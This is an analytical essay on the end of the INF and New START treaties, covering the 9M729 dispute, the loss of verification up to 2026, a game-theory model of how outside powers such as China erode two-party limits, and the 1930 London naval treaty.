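The treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, along with their launchers. Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft remained legal, and each side could reuse the warheads and guidance systems from the missiles it scrapped.

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States | Total |
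|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889 | 677 | 1,566 |
| Shorter-range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 | 1,126 |
| All | 1,846 | 846 | 2,692 |

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The gap in warheads was wider still, because 654 of the Soviet missiles were SS-20s, which carried three warheads each, while every American missile carried one.

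The treaty took effect in June 1988, and both countries had three years to finish the destruction. They exchanged detailed data on their missiles, and inspectors visited bases, storage sites and repair plants, sometimes at short notice. Each side also kept a permanent team outside one missile factory in the other country. These were the first intrusive inspections in a US–Soviet arms treaty. In March 1987, Reagan's negotiators had proposed inspections at any time and place, and they were surprised when Moscow accepted. The final text covered only sites that the treaty named.

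The inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed, although the ban had no end date. From then on, each side had to rely on its satellites and other intelligence. According to the United States, Russia began work on a banned missile a few years later. Continued inspections might not have caught it, since inspectors could visit only the listed sites and had no right to follow a new missile from one design bureau to another.

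### The 9M729

The treaty let a country developing a cruise missile for ships or aircraft test it from land at any range, provided it used a fixed launcher built only for tests. It also allowed ground-launched missiles that could not reach 500 kilometres, and a country could test those from a truck.

In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how Russia had combined two kinds of test (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*). Russia first flew the 9M729 cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as if it were meant for a ship or an aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, as if it were a short-range weapon. Each test looked legal to an observer who did not know that both used the same missile. Together,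 the tests gave Russia a missile that could be launched from a truck and fly a banned distance.

The scheme took advantage of the fact that cruise missiles can turn, circle or stop early, so a short flight shows little about how far they could go. The treaty therefore defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it would cover before its fuel ran out, which the other side had to estimate. The treaty also treated all missiles of one type alike, so if Coats was right, every 9M729 was illegal however far its crew intended to fire it.

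This helps explain why the United States was slow to complain. Russia began the tests in 2008. Rose Gottemoeller, the US official responsible for arms control, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known about a new cruise missile from the start but had learned only later in the series that it was ground-launched. Some members of Congress suspected a political motive for the delay, because the Senate was considering New START in 2010. The Obama administration briefed Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and made the accusation public in July 2014. It did not take the complaint to the treaty's commission until November 2016.

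Publicity may have slowed Russia down. Gottemoeller said in December 2015 that Moscow knew its programme was exposed and had not deployed the missile. According to press reports, Russia deployed it a year later.

Russia denied the violation throughout. Its officials asked for more details, which Coats described as an attempt to find out how the Americans had detected the tests. They acknowledged that the missile existed only after a White House official named it in a speech on 29 November 2017 (covered in CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*). From then on they said that the 9M729 was an improved version of a legal missile and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range.

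On 15 January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to show the 9M729 missile to the Americans if the United States would let Russia examine American missile defence launchers in Romania. Washington refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Eight days later the Russian military displayed a 9M729 canister to foreign officers and journalists, but NATO countries did not attend. The military said the missile was slightly longer than its treaty-compliant predecessor because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system, and that it did not fly further.

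The Americans were right that no one can tell how far a missile flies by looking at its parked canister. A close look at the missile, including its fuel tank, could have narrowed the estimate, but Russia never offered the public anything as informative. The United States never published its tracking data either. For years, outsiders had to choose between a detailed US accusation without the underlying evidence and a Russian denial that did not explain the long fixed-launcher tests.

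The war in Ukraine has made Russia's denial much harder to believe. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country, and Ukrainian officials told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. The claim comes from a country at war with Russia, and Russia could have modified the missile after 2019. Still, a flight that long fits Coats's account far better than Russia's stated limit of 480 kilometres.

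### Russia's countercharges

Russia in turn accused the United States of three violations. It objected to the target rockets used in American missile defence tests, which flew distances the treaty banned. However, the treaty allowed old rocket stages for research, and the targets had never carried weapons. Russia also claimed that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The wording gave this some support, since drones are unmanned and fly on wings, but unlike cruise missiles they return to base.

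Russia's most serious charge concerned Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of a naval missile defence system. The site in Romania became operational in May 2016. It holds its interceptors in the Mk-41, a launcher that American warships also use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that putting a Tomahawk in the Romanian launcher would make the site a banned missile base. The United States answered that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks, and that the treaty covered a launcher only if it had fired a ground-launched cruise missile.

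The American legal argument was sound, but it did little to reassure Russia, because satellites cannot see software. Unlike some other arms treaties, the INF Treaty did not require visible differences between similar systems with different purposes. Washington would have given up little by agreeing to a reciprocal inspection. But even if Russia's complaint about the Romanian site had merit, the site does not explain the 9M729, because by Coats's account Russia had finished the missile's flight tests by 2015, before the site was working.

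### Why the United States left

President Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing both Russia's violation and China's missiles. In December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended the treaty the same day, and it ended on 2 August.

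The case against Russia rested on five years of State Department findings and on the several battalions of missiles that Pompeo and Coats said Russia had deployed. The United States had good legal grounds to leave, but leaving was not necessarily the best response. James Mattis, Trump's defence secretary, had said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage, and withdrawal freed Russia to build openly the missiles it had been building in secret. But staying would have left the United States as the only side keeping the treaty, and neither private talks nor public accusations had brought Russia back into compliance.

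Russia could have left the treaty lawfully. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian defence minister Sergei Ivanov told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted to withdraw so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Coats believed that Russia stayed in to keep the United States constrained while it built its own force. That is an inference about motive, but it fits what Russia did. It also shows a weakness in any exit clause, because a state that can cheat without much risk has little reason to give notice.

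The main evidence about China came from Admiral Harry Harris, then head of US forces in the Pacific, who told Congress in April 2017 that about 95 per cent of the missiles in China's land-based force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. Because China was not a party, it had broken no promise. It had built weapons suited to a war near its own coast while the treaty barred the United States from putting the same kind of weapon on land.

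It is less clear how much this hurt the United States. The treaty still allowed American ships and aircraft to carry missiles of the same range. Land-based launchers are cheaper and harder to find, but they need a host country, and in 2019 no Asian ally had publicly agreed to take them. The United States left the treaty before it had a weapon ready to deploy, as it had with the ABM Treaty in 2001.

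Pompeo's ultimatum concerned only Russia, so nothing China did could have met it. But even full Russian compliance would not have solved the problem Harris raised about China. Russia's violation probably determined when the United States left and how it justified leaving, while China gave it a reason not to try very hard to save the treaty.

### Missiles since 2019

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States launched a cruise missile from an island off California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. Congress had ordered work on such a missile while the treaty was still in force. The treaty allowed this work as long as nobody flew the missile. The Pentagon said the Mk-41 launcher used in the test differed from the one in Romania, but the test showed that an Mk-41 on land could fire a cruise missile, as Russia had long claimed.

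Deployment took longer. In April 2024 the US Army took a truck-mounted system called Typhon to the northern Philippines for an exercise and left it there. Typhon fires Tomahawks, which can reach the Chinese mainland from there. In July the United States and Germany announced that temporary deployments of Typhon and a hypersonic missile called Dark Eagle to Germany would begin in 2026. The first American missiles of this kind to go abroad after the treaty therefore went to Asia, which suggests that China was more than a minor reason for the US withdrawal.

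Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on 21 November 2024. The Pentagon said its design was based on the RS-26, a missile that had worried American critics of Russia while the treaty was in force. Russia had flown the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in one test and about 2,050 kilometres in two others. Under the treaty, a single flight beyond 5,500 kilometres was enough to class a ballistic missile as intercontinental, which exempted it from the ban. Senators asked about this loophole in 1988, and Reagan's chief INF negotiator confirmed it existed.

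Since 2019 Russia had also offered a moratorium, promising not to deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did so first, and had asked NATO to make the same promise. NATO refused because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In December 2021 Russia proposed a version in which neither it nor the United States would place such missiles within range of the other's territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. This would have needed close inspection because mobile missiles could be moved back into range. Russia invaded Ukraine two months later.

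The Russian Foreign Ministry ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that the ministry blamed the spread of American missiles in Europe and Asia. The Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025) reports that it also named the planned deployments in Germany. The complaint had some basis, since Typhon had arrived in the Philippines. But Russia had fielded the 9M729 before the moratorium began and had fired the Oreshnik more than eight months before it ended, so the promise had restrained Russia much less than its wording implied. In December 2025 Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, said that Oreshnik missiles had arrived in his country, and in January 2026 Russia fired another one at western Ukraine.

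## New START, from suspension in 2023 to expiry in 2026

After the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, New START was the only treaty still limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It worked fully until March 2020, when inspections stopped. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Until it expired, both governments said they were keeping to its numerical limits, although each had lost most of its means of checking the other.

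### Verification in a normal year

From February 2018, New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. Without the limit on the total, either country could have stored hundreds of spare launchers and loaded them in a crisis.

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. According to State Department slides, ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two", at sites with only non-deployed ones. When a Type One team arrived at a missile or submarine base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the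 inspectors could still count them.

Inspecting ten missiles a year covered only a small share of several hundred, but it made large-scale cheating risky. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, American inspectors choosing at random would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them in a year, and about 88 per cent over two years. If Russia had overloaded only one missile in a hundred, the yearly chance would have been about 10 per cent, but cheating on that scale would have gained Russia very little.

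The two sides also exchanged full databases every March and September, with warhead totals for each base. Between exchanges, they sent each other 43 kinds of notification. One, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported any heavy bomber that left its home country for more than 24 hours. They could share telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, from up to five launches a year.

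Each country used all 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* records 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications by the time the pandemic stopped the visits. Nine years at the maximum rate of 36 a year would have produced 324, so the earlier Ukraine crisis, when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, cannot have interrupted inspections for long.

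### The breakdown, 2020 to 2023

The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The treaty was due to expire the following February. The first Trump administration had tried and failed to bring China into the talks. Late in 2020 it offered Russia a short extension in return for a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, which Russia rejected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Joe Biden agreed to the full five-year extension two weeks after taking office, while inspections were still paused.

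The United States had converted some of its launchers so that they no longer counted as nuclear, and Russia had already complained that it could not verify that the changes were permanent. The Federation of American Scientists noted before the pandemic that Russia had written to the US Congress about this. The treaty did not require permanent changes, so the United States had the better legal case. But Russia was right that the changes might not last. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million for work on reopening converted submarine launch tubes once the treaty ended.

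The treaty's commission, the body for settling such disputes, last met in October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023). Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months later.

Starting in June 2022, the United States told Russia that it was ready to host inspectors again. In August, Russia refused an American inspection, saying that its own inspectors had trouble reaching American sites. That claim is hard to test because Russia had not announced a visit to the United States since February 2020.

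The two governments arranged to discuss the problem at a commission meeting in Cairo in late November. Russia postponed the meeting a day before it was due to begin because of a decision "at the political level", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*. The treaty required the commission to meet within 45 days of a requested date, but Russia would not reschedule, citing American conduct over Ukraine. On 30 January 2023 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that New START "may well fall victim" to American support for Kyiv, as the Washington Examiner's *Russia blocks US arms control inspectors in blow to milestone treaty* reported. The next day the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia as compliant.

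Vladimir Putin announced the suspension in February 2023. He said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Russia would resume participation only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. Russia gave formal notice of the suspension on 28 February.

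Russia's attempt at linkage failed, as Gorbachev's had at Reykjavik. Washington wanted inspections, but not enough to abandon Ukraine for them. Russia gave up its right to inspect American bases and got no change in American policy.

By suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing from it, Russia could stop sharing data at once and still ask the United States to observe the limits. Withdrawal required three months' notice, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). The State Department replied in March that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia remained bound. General treaty law does let a state suspend a treaty after a material breach by the other side, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) alleges one. The statement refers to "illegitimate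 steps" under specific provisions but does not identify them. Its main example is American missile defence, which the treaty mentioned in its preamble but did not cap.

### What stopped and what continued

In March 2023 the United States proposed an emergency meeting of the commission, and Russia refused. The United States then began withholding what Russia was withholding. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four steps, on data, notifications, inspections and telemetry, and includes a promise to reverse them if Russia complies again. The United States still published its own overall totals in May.

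| Activity | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting inspections | Ready from June 2022; visas revoked by June 2023 | Refused from August 2022 |
| Half-yearly data | Withheld from March 2023 | Withheld from March 2023 |
| Treaty notifications | Withheld from June 2023 | Withheld from 28 February 2023 |
| Telemetry | Withheld from 2023 | Withheld from 2023 |
| Numerical limits | Said it would keep them | Said it would keep them |
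| Missile launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Continued | Said it would continue |

The last row concerns a separate agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1988. Each side notifies the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, and gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. A test launch can look like the start of an attack, so the country testing the missile wants its rival to know in advance. Radar and satellites would soon show most of what the notice reveals, and neither side has to admit foreign inspectors. The United States also kept sending notices of major exercises under a 1989 agreement.

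The numerical limits were harder to maintain without verification. The State Department said in its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) that it had high confidence Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads when it last shared data, and the department thought Russia might have exceeded it slightly during parts of the year. In December 2024, Russia repeated that it would keep to the limits but declined to discuss the American concern.

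A small excess over the warhead limit would not have changed the military balance, and the department did not claim that it threatened American security. The department conceded that inspections would not have removed all doubt about the exact number, but the lost measures had existed to reduce this kind of doubt. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that in three consecutive reports the United States could not confirm that Russia had kept to the limit, although none found a breakout. Opponents of arms control could now point to a treaty that Russia might be breaking and that the United States could not check.

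### The offer of another year

The 2021 extension was the only one the treaty allowed. To keep the limits after 5 February 2026, the two countries needed either a new treaty or a simple pledge. On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides pledge to observe the central limits for one more year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like "a good idea", but the United States never formally replied.

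Just before the treaty expired, US and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi about Ukraine discussed an extension. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) cites an Axios report that they considered an informal six-month arrangement. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that any extension could only be formal, which seemed inconsistent with Putin's own offer of voluntary limits. On the day the treaty expired, Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

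The same day, the two countries agreed to restore the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021. Senior officers can use it to ask about a worrying deployment, but it does not replace the data and inspections that once helped answer such questions.

American officials argued against another year of the limits, saying they covered the wrong weapons and too few countries. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, complained on 6 February that New START left out tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and of which Russia has far more. It also left out China and new Russian systems such as the nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China's nuclear stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600, and would pass 1,000 by 2030.

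China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, answered that his country would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because its forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 warheads each. He also urged Washington to accept Putin's offer. Russia said it would not press Beijing to join and argued that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France, both US allies, according to Fox News (2026).

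In January 2026 Trump told the New York Times that he would make a deal with Russia even without China. His administration therefore had room to accept the extra year and still ask for a broader treaty.

Accepting the offer would probably have done the United States little harm. The country had already observed the limits for almost six years without inspections, and it could not have added many warheads to its missiles within a few months. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia might add warheads faster if both sides began a race. The offer did favour Russia in one respect, because it did not cover Russia's tactical and newer weapons. Accepting it would also have meant keeping a limit that Washington suspected Russia had exceeded. These are good reasons not to accept such terms permanently, but they are weaker reasons to refuse them for one year, which would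 have allowed time to negotiate.

### Did the war end the treaty?

The Russian government blames American hostility over Ukraine and American missile defences. In July 2026 its envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, also accused Washington of letting the treaty lapse because it wanted to be able to expand its arsenal quickly, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. DiNanno had lent this accusation some support in February, when he said that the United States retained undeployed nuclear capacity that the president could order into use, though Russia has spare capacity too.

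In the American account, Russia broke the treaty first, and a two-country agreement no longer made sense. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) argued that the treaty had constrained the United States while Russia exploited its terms. DiNanno said that an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible.

Chinese officials put the main responsibility on Washington. Shen called the United States the "culprit" behind a worsening arms race and said it talked up China's arsenal to avoid its own duty to disarm. China's point about numbers is sound, but it does not explain why China publishes so little about its forces. For example, China could give notice of more of its missile tests without giving up any warheads.

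The war explains the loss of inspections well. Inspections had continued after 2014, and in late 2022 the two governments had arranged a meeting to resume them. Russia cancelled it and openly cited Ukraine as the reason. The war also left less time to prepare a successor treaty, because Washington had broken off the strategic stability talks in which the two sides might have done so.

The war in Ukraine explains the end of the limits less well than the end of the inspections. Russia kept offering to observe the limits during the war, and Putin's offer of September 2025 did not require the United States to stop helping Ukraine. American objections also predated the invasion. The first Trump administration wanted to include China and cover more Russian weapons, and New START came within days of expiring in 2021, a year before the war began. Without the war, inspections would probably have continued,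 but a successor treaty would still have had to overcome American doubts about leaving China out.

The war may have done more lasting damage to the practice of keeping arms control separate from other disputes. In 2023 Ryabkov rejected "compartmentalization", in which he said the United States picked the subjects it cared about and ignored Russia's. Two days before the treaty expired, he said that a strategic dialogue would need "far-reaching shifts" in overall American policy towards Russia. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that fully separate nuclear talks are probably no longer possible. That seems right for inspections and long negotiations, but Putin's offer shows that Russia could still separate a simple numerical pledge from the war when it wanted to.

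### After February 2026

When the treaty expired, Russia's Foreign Ministry declared that neither side was bound any longer. On 11 February, however, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. He thought Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. The following week, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, was asked whether there was a "gentlemen's agreement" to that effect and said he knew of none, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*. If both countries are staying within the limits, then, they are doing so by separate choice, and either could stop without telling the other.

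Expert estimates at the time of the expiry gave each country about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads. That is more than 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead. The Federation of American Scientists estimated how many more each side could load onto the missiles and bombers it already had, or soon could have:

| Possible extra warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
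| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

Bombers would be quickest, since crews could load weapons stored at American bases within days or weeks. The submarines would take many months because each would have to return to port in turn. The top figure for land-based missiles includes filling 50 empty American silos, which would probably take several years. The federation considers a maximum increase on both sides highly unlikely.

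These numbers describe what each side could add after the expiry, not what it has added. Under the treaty, a change of a few hundred warheads would have appeared in the next half-yearly data exchange. Now each government has to detect such a change with its own intelligence, and the public depends on what the two governments choose to disclose.

The quick talks that Peskov described in February did not take place. In August a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue between Russia and the United States and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September Peskov said that negotiations should have started "yesterday", because a replacement would need long and meticulous work by experts (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 11 November Russia and its military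 allies were still expressing regret that Putin's offer had come to nothing (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026).

Eight days later Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. In a declaration, they repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation of nuclear weapons", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. They set no deadline or format and did not commit to a treaty, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

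Ozimek (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that the three governments published nearly identical texts, differing mainly in the order of the names. Agreement was easy partly because the wording avoided the old dispute by letting China promise to discuss nuclear risks without accepting a limit on warheads. China still holds that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

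Xi made a more specific proposal for a mechanism that would let the three powers communicate in a crisis. This would be easier to agree on than a cap on warheads, and it would not require China to reveal the size of its arsenal. After the summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that working-level coordination would continue, but the three governments had yet to say when or where the nuclear dialogue would begin, or who would attend.

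## How the growth of outside powers undoes two-party limits

Each time the United States gave up the limits in one of the three nuclear treaties, it cited countries that the treaty did not bind: "rogue" states in 2001, and China in 2018 and 2026. A limit between two states can lose its value to one of them when an outside power builds what the limit forbids. A simple game theory model predicts when this will happen and which party will break the agreement first.

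### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose two rivals choose each year whether to keep to a limit or arm. If both keep to it, each gets a payoff R. If both arm, each gets P, which is lower because both have spent money and neither is safer. A state that arms in secret while the other keeps its promise gets T, the highest payoff, but only for one year, because the other then finds out and arms too. Each state values a payoff next year at δ (delta) times the same payoff now, where δ is a number between 0 and 1.

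Keeping to the limit for ever is worth R/(1−δ). Cheating brings T in the first year and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If a government gets 5 from cheating while its rival complies (T), 3 from mutual restraint (R) and 1 from an arms race (P), it does better by keeping the limit only when it values the next round's payoffs at more than 0.5 of the current round's. If an outside power's growth lowers R to 2, this threshold rises to 0.75, and a government that values the next round at 0.65, which used to keep the limit, now does better by cheating. If R falls to 1, restraint is worth no more than an arms race, and the government gains nothing from the limit.

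The model assumes that the payoffs stay the same each year, that the game has no known last year, that each side responds to cheating by arming permanently, and that cheating is detected within a year. If cheating goes undetected for two years, the first threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Poor verification and a growing outside power therefore each make the other more damaging to two-party limits.

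The most important assumption is that the outsider's growth lowers R but not T or P. If it lowered all three by 1, the threshold would stay at 0.5, because the state would be worse off by the same amount whether it armed or not. An outsider's growth therefore undermines a limit only if the forbidden weapons would help against that outsider.

### When only one party suffers

The growth of an outside power rarely hurts both parties equally. In the table, both states have a δ of 0.65, and in the last two cases the outsider's growth hurts only state A.

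| Case | R for A | Threshold for A | R for B | Threshold for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside power | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | Both keep the limit |
| Growth hurts both | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 | Both have reason to cheat |
| Growth hurts only A | 2 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.5 | A breaks the limit first |
| Growth hurts only A, and B concedes 0.5 to A | 2.5 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.625 | Both keep the limit |

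In the third case, B still wants the agreement but loses it. B would do better to give A a concession, as in the last row, provided A gains as much from it as B loses.

State A can abandon the limit by cheating or by withdrawing. If it cheats, it gets a year of T, the payoff from exceeding the limit while the other side still complies. Lawful withdrawal gives the other side notice, so A goes straight to P, the payoff when neither side complies. A therefore gains from withdrawing only once R, the payoff when both comply, has fallen below P, but it can gain from cheating well before that. A state that is moderately unhappy with a treaty has more reason to cheat than to leave.

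### The three treaties

The ABM Treaty fits the model best. North Korea's missiles worried the United States far more than they worried Russia, and the United States withdrew from the treaty although Russia wanted to keep it. Outside powers were the main cause, although the United States acted on a forecast of their growth. Good relations with Russia made withdrawal easier, because Bush did not expect an arms race to follow. In the model's terms, R had fallen and P had risen. That would explain why the treaty survived the hostility of the 1980s and ended when the two countries were getting on well.

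Under the INF Treaty, the growth of outside powers hurt Russia first. A prepared statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2017) described Russia's long-standing complaint about third countries with intermediate-range missiles, all of them nearer to Russia than to the United States. A missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres in Iran or Pakistan can reach Russian cities but not American ones. Russian officials talked of leaving the treaty for this reason in 2007, and according to the United States, Russia began testing the banned 9M729 missile the next year. The model predicts this order of events, but the order does not prove that Russia tested the missile because of those countries. The only country known to have accused Russia of firing the missile at it is Ukraine, which was not among the neighbours Russia had complained about.

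China's growing missile force later put the United States at a disadvantage. The Washington Free Beacon's *PACOM Chief* reports that Admiral Harris told senators in 2018 that Chinese missiles threatened American bases and ships in the western Pacific, and that the United States had no comparable land-based missiles.

One objection is that the United States could already reach Chinese targets with missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed. If those missiles served the purpose as well as the banned ones could, China's growth barely lowered the treaty's value to Washington, and R stayed close to 3.

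Ships and aircraft can only partly replace land-based missiles. A warship has a fixed number of launch tubes, needs many of them for its own defence, and generally has to return to port to reload. Aircraft need runways, and Chinese missiles can hit those within reach of China. Truck-mounted launchers are cheaper and easier to hide. This shows that land-based missiles would have been useful, but not that the United States urgently needed them. The first such launcher arrived in the Philippines nearly five years after the treaty ended, and Harris himself thought the United States was right to keep to the treaty while it was in force. So R had probably fallen for Washington, but not to the level of P.

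Russia's cheating could explain the American withdrawal without any role for China. In the model, once one side cheats, the other no longer gets R and stops complying. However, General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking US military officer, shared Defence Secretary Mattis's view that the violation gave Russia little military advantage. He told senators in 2017 that Washington could respond within the treaty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Can Respond to Russian Violations Without Breaking INF Treaty*. He worried that failing to enforce one agreement made the others less convincing. If Russia's violation did so little military damage, China becomes a more plausible reason for leaving. China was a contributing cause of the American withdrawal, and other outside powers may have contributed to the Russian violation that preceded it.

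New START fits this pattern only in part. Russia stopped the inspections over Ukraine, not over a third country's arsenal. China's growth is relevant to the later American refusal to keep the limits, and the party that felt threatened by China was again the one that gave them up. How much that growth lowered the treaty's value depends on what American warheads are for. If they are for retaliation, 1,550 are enough to devastate both Russia and China, and a larger Chinese arsenal changes little unless it can destroy American weapons before they are launched. If they are for destroying enemy missiles in their silos, each new Chinese silo adds a target. American planners do aim at such targets, so China's growth was a contributing cause. But it looks more like a justification than a reason for refusing to keep the limits even one more year, because the United States could not have increased its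 arsenal quickly.

### Bringing the outsiders in

The most direct remedy is to bring the outside powers into the treaty. The United States and Russia tried this with the INF Treaty on 25 October 2007, when their ambassadors sent a joint statement to the UN General Assembly. *Joint United States-Russian Statement on the Treaty on the Elimination of Intermediate-Range* (Churkin and Khalilzad, 2007) called on "all interested countries" to discuss giving the ban "a global character". Countries that joined would destroy any missiles of the banned kind and end the programmes that made them.

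Vitaly Churkin called it "paradoxical" that a treaty with no end date limited so few states, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 17th meeting* (2007). The American delegate, Christina Rocca, said other countries' missiles had received little attention during the Cold War, but their number was now growing every day.

The statement named no country, set no date for talks and offered nothing in return. The two sponsors would have kept their long-range missiles and their air- and sea-launched ones, while China would have had to scrap most of its land-based missiles. China also already benefited from American and Russian restraint without accepting limits of its own. No state with a large force of the missiles in question gave it up in response. To have a better chance, the offer would have had to include something China wanted, such as limits on American sea-launched missiles.

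### Unequal ceilings and short terms

A treaty can also give its parties different limits. In April 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The figures are from the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*:

| Maximum tonnage on 31 December 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
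|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Japan accepted a treaty limit of 60 per cent of the American tonnage in the heaviest cruisers, but the United States also promised to delay the last three of its 18 ships. It planned to complete only the first 15, totalling 150,000 tons, by 1935. Until the last three arrived, Japan would have about 72 per cent of the American tonnage. This is the kind of concession in the last row of the model's table, and Washington gave up little by making it because it had not built the ships yet.

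The concession delayed the dispute over equality but did not settle it. Japan had made clear in 1930 that it would not stay bound after 1936, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). Its delegates walked out of the next naval conference on 15 January 1936, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts, and Japan itself became an outside power. China might likewise object to a permanently lower nuclear ceiling because it would be unequal. A ceiling that rose in stages would be easier for China to accept, but would allow the growth that worries Washington.

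Short terms let the parties revise the limits before they become intolerable. The 1930 treaty ran for less than seven years and required a new conference in 1935. But a fixed term weakens the threat that sustains cooperation in the model, because a state that expects no renewal has nothing to lose by cheating in the last year. The 1922 Washington naval treaty provided another way to revise limits. Article XXI, in the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, let a party call a conference if changed circumstances affected its security, but the others had to agree before it could build anything.

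### The escalator clause of 1930

The London treaty went further because France and Italy, which could not settle their own naval rivalry, refused to join its tonnage limits. Britain feared that their competition in the Mediterranean would leave it too weak there. Article 21, which became known as the "escalator clause", therefore let a party build beyond its limit if it believed that new construction by an outside power had materially affected its security. The party first had to tell the others how much more it needed and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

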